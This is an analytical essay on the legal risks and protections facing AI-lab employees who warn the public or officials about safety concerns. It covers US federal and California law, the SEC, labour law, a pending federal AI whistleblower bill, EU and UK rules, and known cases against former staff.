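Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. It doesn't cover a public post or a conversation with a reporter. A confidential letter to an official might not qualify either, if it describes a danger but no suspected violation of law.

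Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or in a policy the agreements refer to. If a company didn't do this for an employee, it can't collect the extra damages or legal fees from them, which would reduce the $3 million in the example to $1 million.

### Defamation

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. The company or any manager whom readers can identify could sue. In California, they have one year from publication to do so.

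The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that labeling a statement as opinion does not protect the speaker from a defamation claim if the statement implies a fact that could be proved false. "In my opinion, the chief executive lied to the board about the test" implies such a fact, while "The leadership is reckless" very probably does not.

A true statement can't be defamatory, however much damage it does. On matters of public concern, the person suing generally has to prove that the statement was false. A well-known company or chief executive would probably count as a public figure, and would also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. This rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases that extended it beyond public officials. A little-known middle manager would have an easier case, because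 proving carelessness may be enough.

The researcher saw the test stop after five days, so saying so carries little defamation risk. But she only heard from a colleague that the chief executive had ordered the stop. Writing "a colleague told me" would not protect her if that claim were false, because a person who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable as if it were her own.

Even a weak lawsuit can ruin someone who has to pay lawyers for two years. Many states therefore have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which companies and powerful people bring mainly to silence critics. California's law, section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure, normally gives the researcher 60 days after receiving the complaint to ask the judge to throw the case out early. She has to show that the claim arises from speech about a public issue, which a warning about AI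 safety almost certainly is. The company must then produce enough evidence to show that it could win. The two sides usually stop exchanging evidence while the motion is pending, which keeps her costs down, and if she wins the motion, the company pays her legal fees.

In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the state's anti-SLAPP law can also apply to contract claims. A company could still defeat an anti-SLAPP motion if it has a valid confidentiality agreement and the post clearly breaks it. The law doesn't apply to federal claims, so a company could add one under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and keep that part of the case going.

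### Telling an agency or a manager in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who take information to a government agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of law, even if she turns out to be wrong. The section doesn't cover disclosures to reporters, the public or outside safety organisations, so OpenAI's three dismissed researchers could not have relied on it for their conversations with METR. It also contains an exception for trade secrets, which employers can use against staff who reveal them.

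If the researcher reported a violation and was then dismissed, she would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because the company usually knows far more about its reasons than she does. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. The burden on the employer would help the executive only if she had reasonable cause to think the launch was illegal, not just unwise.

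California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some safety staff more protection. It protects them when they warn that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, if the warning goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a powerful model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

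Sayidali and colleagues reasonably criticise this threshold as too high, but they omit that SB 53 also protects these employees when they report a violation of the act itself. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the researcher's company had promised in its framework to finish a full evaluation before every launch, the five-day test could be a violation even if she couldn't show that anyone was likely to die.

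The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would qualify because she tested models for dangerous behaviour. Coxon spent most of his career training models, so he probably wouldn't have qualified before he moved to safety research in his last week. The act's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, so the act is much more useful to someone who reports before resigning.

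New York covers a wider range of workers. Under section 740 of its Labor Law, current and former employees can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The report can go to a supervisor or a public body, and a newspaper does not count as a public body.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what American companies tell investors. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

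In July 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit terms became public, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They alleged that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff had to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

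The release that OpenAI used in 2024 preserved the right to give information to agencies. The complaint covered several kinds of agreement, so both accounts could be accurate. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

The SEC route is attractive because a whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of them. On a $10 million penalty, that is $1 million to $3 million. But her information has to concern securities law. The five-day test would qualify if the company had told investors that it always tested for three weeks, but probably not if it had promised them nothing about testing.

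Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections don't cover disclosures to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper reporter about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because Congress had listed who could receive a protected report and left reporters off the list. The auditors would very probably also have lost if they had posted the same information online.

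### Working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act can protect some of what employees say in public. It gives most private-sector workers, unionized or not, the right to act together to improve their pay and conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this right includes appeals to people outside the workplace. Colleagues who posted together about unsafe hours or exit papers that threatened their equity would have a good claim.

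A warning about what a model might do to humanity is much harder to fit into the National Labor Relations Act than a complaint about working conditions. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The act also excludes supervisors, so someone as senior as Jan Leike, who led a team, could not normally use it.

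In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering workers an exit agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board often reverses its decisions when a new president takes office, so the researcher would need a lawyer to check whether this one still applies.

### The federal AI whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. One reason for the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is that AI companies allegedly use restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements, which discourage staff from making whistleblower disclosures. In one week, 22 groups wrote to support the bill.

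The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect those who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, the police, a member of Congress, or a manager. The bill would not protect them if they told a reporter or the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's thread or the unnamed staff in Mills's article.

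Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face as a test case. They argue that if an OpenAI employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Under SB 53, she would have had to connect the danger to a possible incident with at least 51 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, unless OpenAI had also violated the act. Under the federal bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

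An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could usually take the company to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs.

An employee would have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, because the complaint would follow procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law. The six-year deadline mentioned in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the court case, and an employee who relied on it when filing her complaint could lose her claim.

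The bill would be less useful to someone who had already resigned, since she would have no job to get back. It would still forbid blacklisting her, and no contract could waive its protections or force her into arbitration first.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment improved on the original bill by adding contractors, but the original already covered them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending.

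According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not finished the defence bill by November 17 either. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again with new bills.

A House bill could weaken California's whistleblower protections. The office of one of its authors says the bill would federalize the safety laws that three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed for the most advanced models, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The whistleblower sections of SB 53, California's frontier safety law, might survive or a federal version might replace them, so a researcher can't count on them staying as they are.

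### Going public in Europe

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects a person who goes public after reporting a breach to a public authority and getting no appropriate action in time, whether or not she also reported it internally. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She can also go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably fail to act, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation.

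The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, under Article 87 of that act. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce the serious risks they find. A researcher at an AI company's Dublin office who thought a five-day test broke that duty could report it in January and, if nothing happened, go public in April or July.

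That would not help with a model due out in two weeks. She would have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest, and a court might not accept a short test as enough evidence.

If she met the conditions, the directive would also protect her from liability for defamation or for disclosing trade secrets. She would need reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No American law discussed here gives such broad protection to someone who goes public.

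British law protects some disclosures about dangers that aren't illegal. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker's disclosure can qualify for protection if she reasonably believes that it shows a danger to someone's health or safety and that it is in the public interest. This could matter to staff at Google DeepMind in London. To be protected when she goes public, she must also reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably overall. Normally, she must also have told her employer or an official regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

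When judges decide whether a former employee acted reasonably in disclosing a concern, they consider whom she told. That could favour telling a reporter, who can check the claim and leave out harmful details, over publishing a post that anyone can read. A researcher in San Francisco usually couldn't use British or EU whistleblower protections.

### Is posting riskier?

A former employee who reveals a lab's secret breaks her confidentiality agreement whether she posts it herself or gives it to a reporter, even if the reporter's article never appears. Trade secret law also usually treats the two alike. In defamation law, telling one other person counts as publication, so a source can be liable for a false claim she made in an interview.

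A post makes the company's case easier to prove because it identifies the speaker and preserves her exact words. When a former employee speaks anonymously to a reporter, the company has to identify her and then work out what she said, perhaps from internal messages, since the article may contain details from other people.

A post also makes her the publisher. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, X isn't legally responsible for what its users write, so the company would have to sue her. If a newspaper had published her warning, the company could sue the newspaper, which has lawyers and often insurance. The newspaper also has constitutional protection that she lacks. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that media outlets could broadcast an illegally made recording of public importance because they had no part in making it. The ruling did not protect whoever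 made the recording, and it would not excuse a source who broke her contract.

The speaker's risk of being sued depends partly on whether the company can identify them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company can identify everyone who posts and one in five people who talk to reporters, and that it sues one in 20 of those it identifies for revealing a secret. Someone who posts the five-day figure would have a 5% chance of being sued, compared with 1% for someone who gives it to a reporter.

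Now suppose she posts only that testing was too short, and the company would sue one in 500 people over a remark like that. Her chance of being sued falls to 0.2%, lower than the source's. A careful post can therefore be safer than a frank interview. People who post warnings under their own names may be relying on this, since Coxon, Leike and Sharma all left out the kind of detail a confidentiality agreement most clearly covers.

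### Three statements

The table applies each rule to three things the researcher might disclose, assuming that what she says is true and the document is genuine.

| Rule | "The leadership puts launches ahead of safety" | "Managers cut the test of an unreleased model to five days" | A copy of the internal test schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Probably no breach, if it reveals nothing internal | Very likely a breach | A breach, and keeping the copy may be another |
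| Non-disparagement clause | A breach | Probably a breach, even though it is true | Probably a breach if she uses it to criticise |
| Equity terms | At risk if they punish criticism | At risk if they punish a breach of confidence | At risk if they punish a breach of confidence |
| Trade secret law | No claim | A weak claim unless rivals could profit from the figure | A stronger claim if it shows testing methods or launch plans |
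| Trade secret immunity | Not needed | Covers a confidential report of a suspected violation to an official or lawyer | Also covers a court filing under seal |
| Defamation | Opinion, unless it implies false facts | No liability | No liability, if she describes it accurately |
| California section 1102.5 | Too vague to show a violation | Protects a report to an agency or manager if she reasonably suspects a violation | The same, but the trade secret exception is a bigger risk |
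| SB 53 | Too vague | Protects current safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act through its channels | The same |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Little use without facts about investors | The company may not impede a report of a possible securities violation to the SEC | The same |
| National Labor Relations Act | Possible only if staff are jointly protesting about working conditions | Unlikely, unless the short test put staff at risk | Very unlikely |
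| Federal AI bill, if passed | Too vague | Would protect a report to an agency, Congress or a manager about a substantial danger | The same, if she acted lawfully |
| EU directive | Too vague to identify a breach | Could protect a public post if the test broke the AI Act and she met Article 15's conditions | The same, unless she committed a crime to get it |
| UK law | Too little factual content | Could protect a public post that shows a danger, if posting was reasonable | The same, but publishing the whole document is harder to justify |

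If she isn't bound by a non-disparagement clause, she can express the opinion publicly at little risk. Whistleblower laws give the opinion almost no protection, because they require information about a violation or a danger. The five-day figure is the kind of information those laws are meant to protect, but in the United States they protect her only if she reports it to the right recipient.

The schedule is the former employee's best evidence, but it is also the riskiest thing for her to post. If it also describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, posting all of it could reveal a real trade secret that she didn't need to include in her warning. A reporter could look at the schedule and publish only the dates, but the former employee would still have broken her agreement by handing it over.

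### Who has been sued?

No AI company is publicly known to have sued a former employee for warning the public about the dangers of AI. Companies have sued departing staff for other reasons. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI.

The closest case involves Meta, which develops AI models, though the book at issue is mostly about its social networks. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, published *Careless People* in March 2025. Meta took her to private arbitration, claiming that the book broke a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 exit agreement. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, without deciding whether it was true. The order didn't bind her publisher, which kept selling it.

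Meta's case against Wynn-Williams shows that a company can act quickly on a non-disparagement clause. It also suggests that the lack of known lawsuits is only weak evidence that speakers are safe, because arbitration is private and a lawyer's threatening letter may never become public. Wynn-Williams was already promoting a widely publicised book, so people noticed when she had to stop.

AI companies also have practical reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would draw more attention to the warning and might force the company to hand over its test records. Suing a safety researcher would look especially bad for a company that presents itself as careful.

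OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in May 2024. In an October 2026 statement on the three dismissed researchers, reprinted by Financial Express, the company said it does not "terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". According to Engadget, one of the three, Jasmine Wang, warned staff who raised concerns that they "could be next, without being told why".

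Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements as well. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company was removing them from its standard paperwork. He said people who had signed one were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The company put a similar commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

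Neither company's promise about non-disparagement releases former staff from their confidentiality agreements, so neither company has promised to let the researcher publish the five-day figure. "A Right to Warn" asked companies to allow such disclosures when other channels failed, but no leading AI company appears to have agreed.
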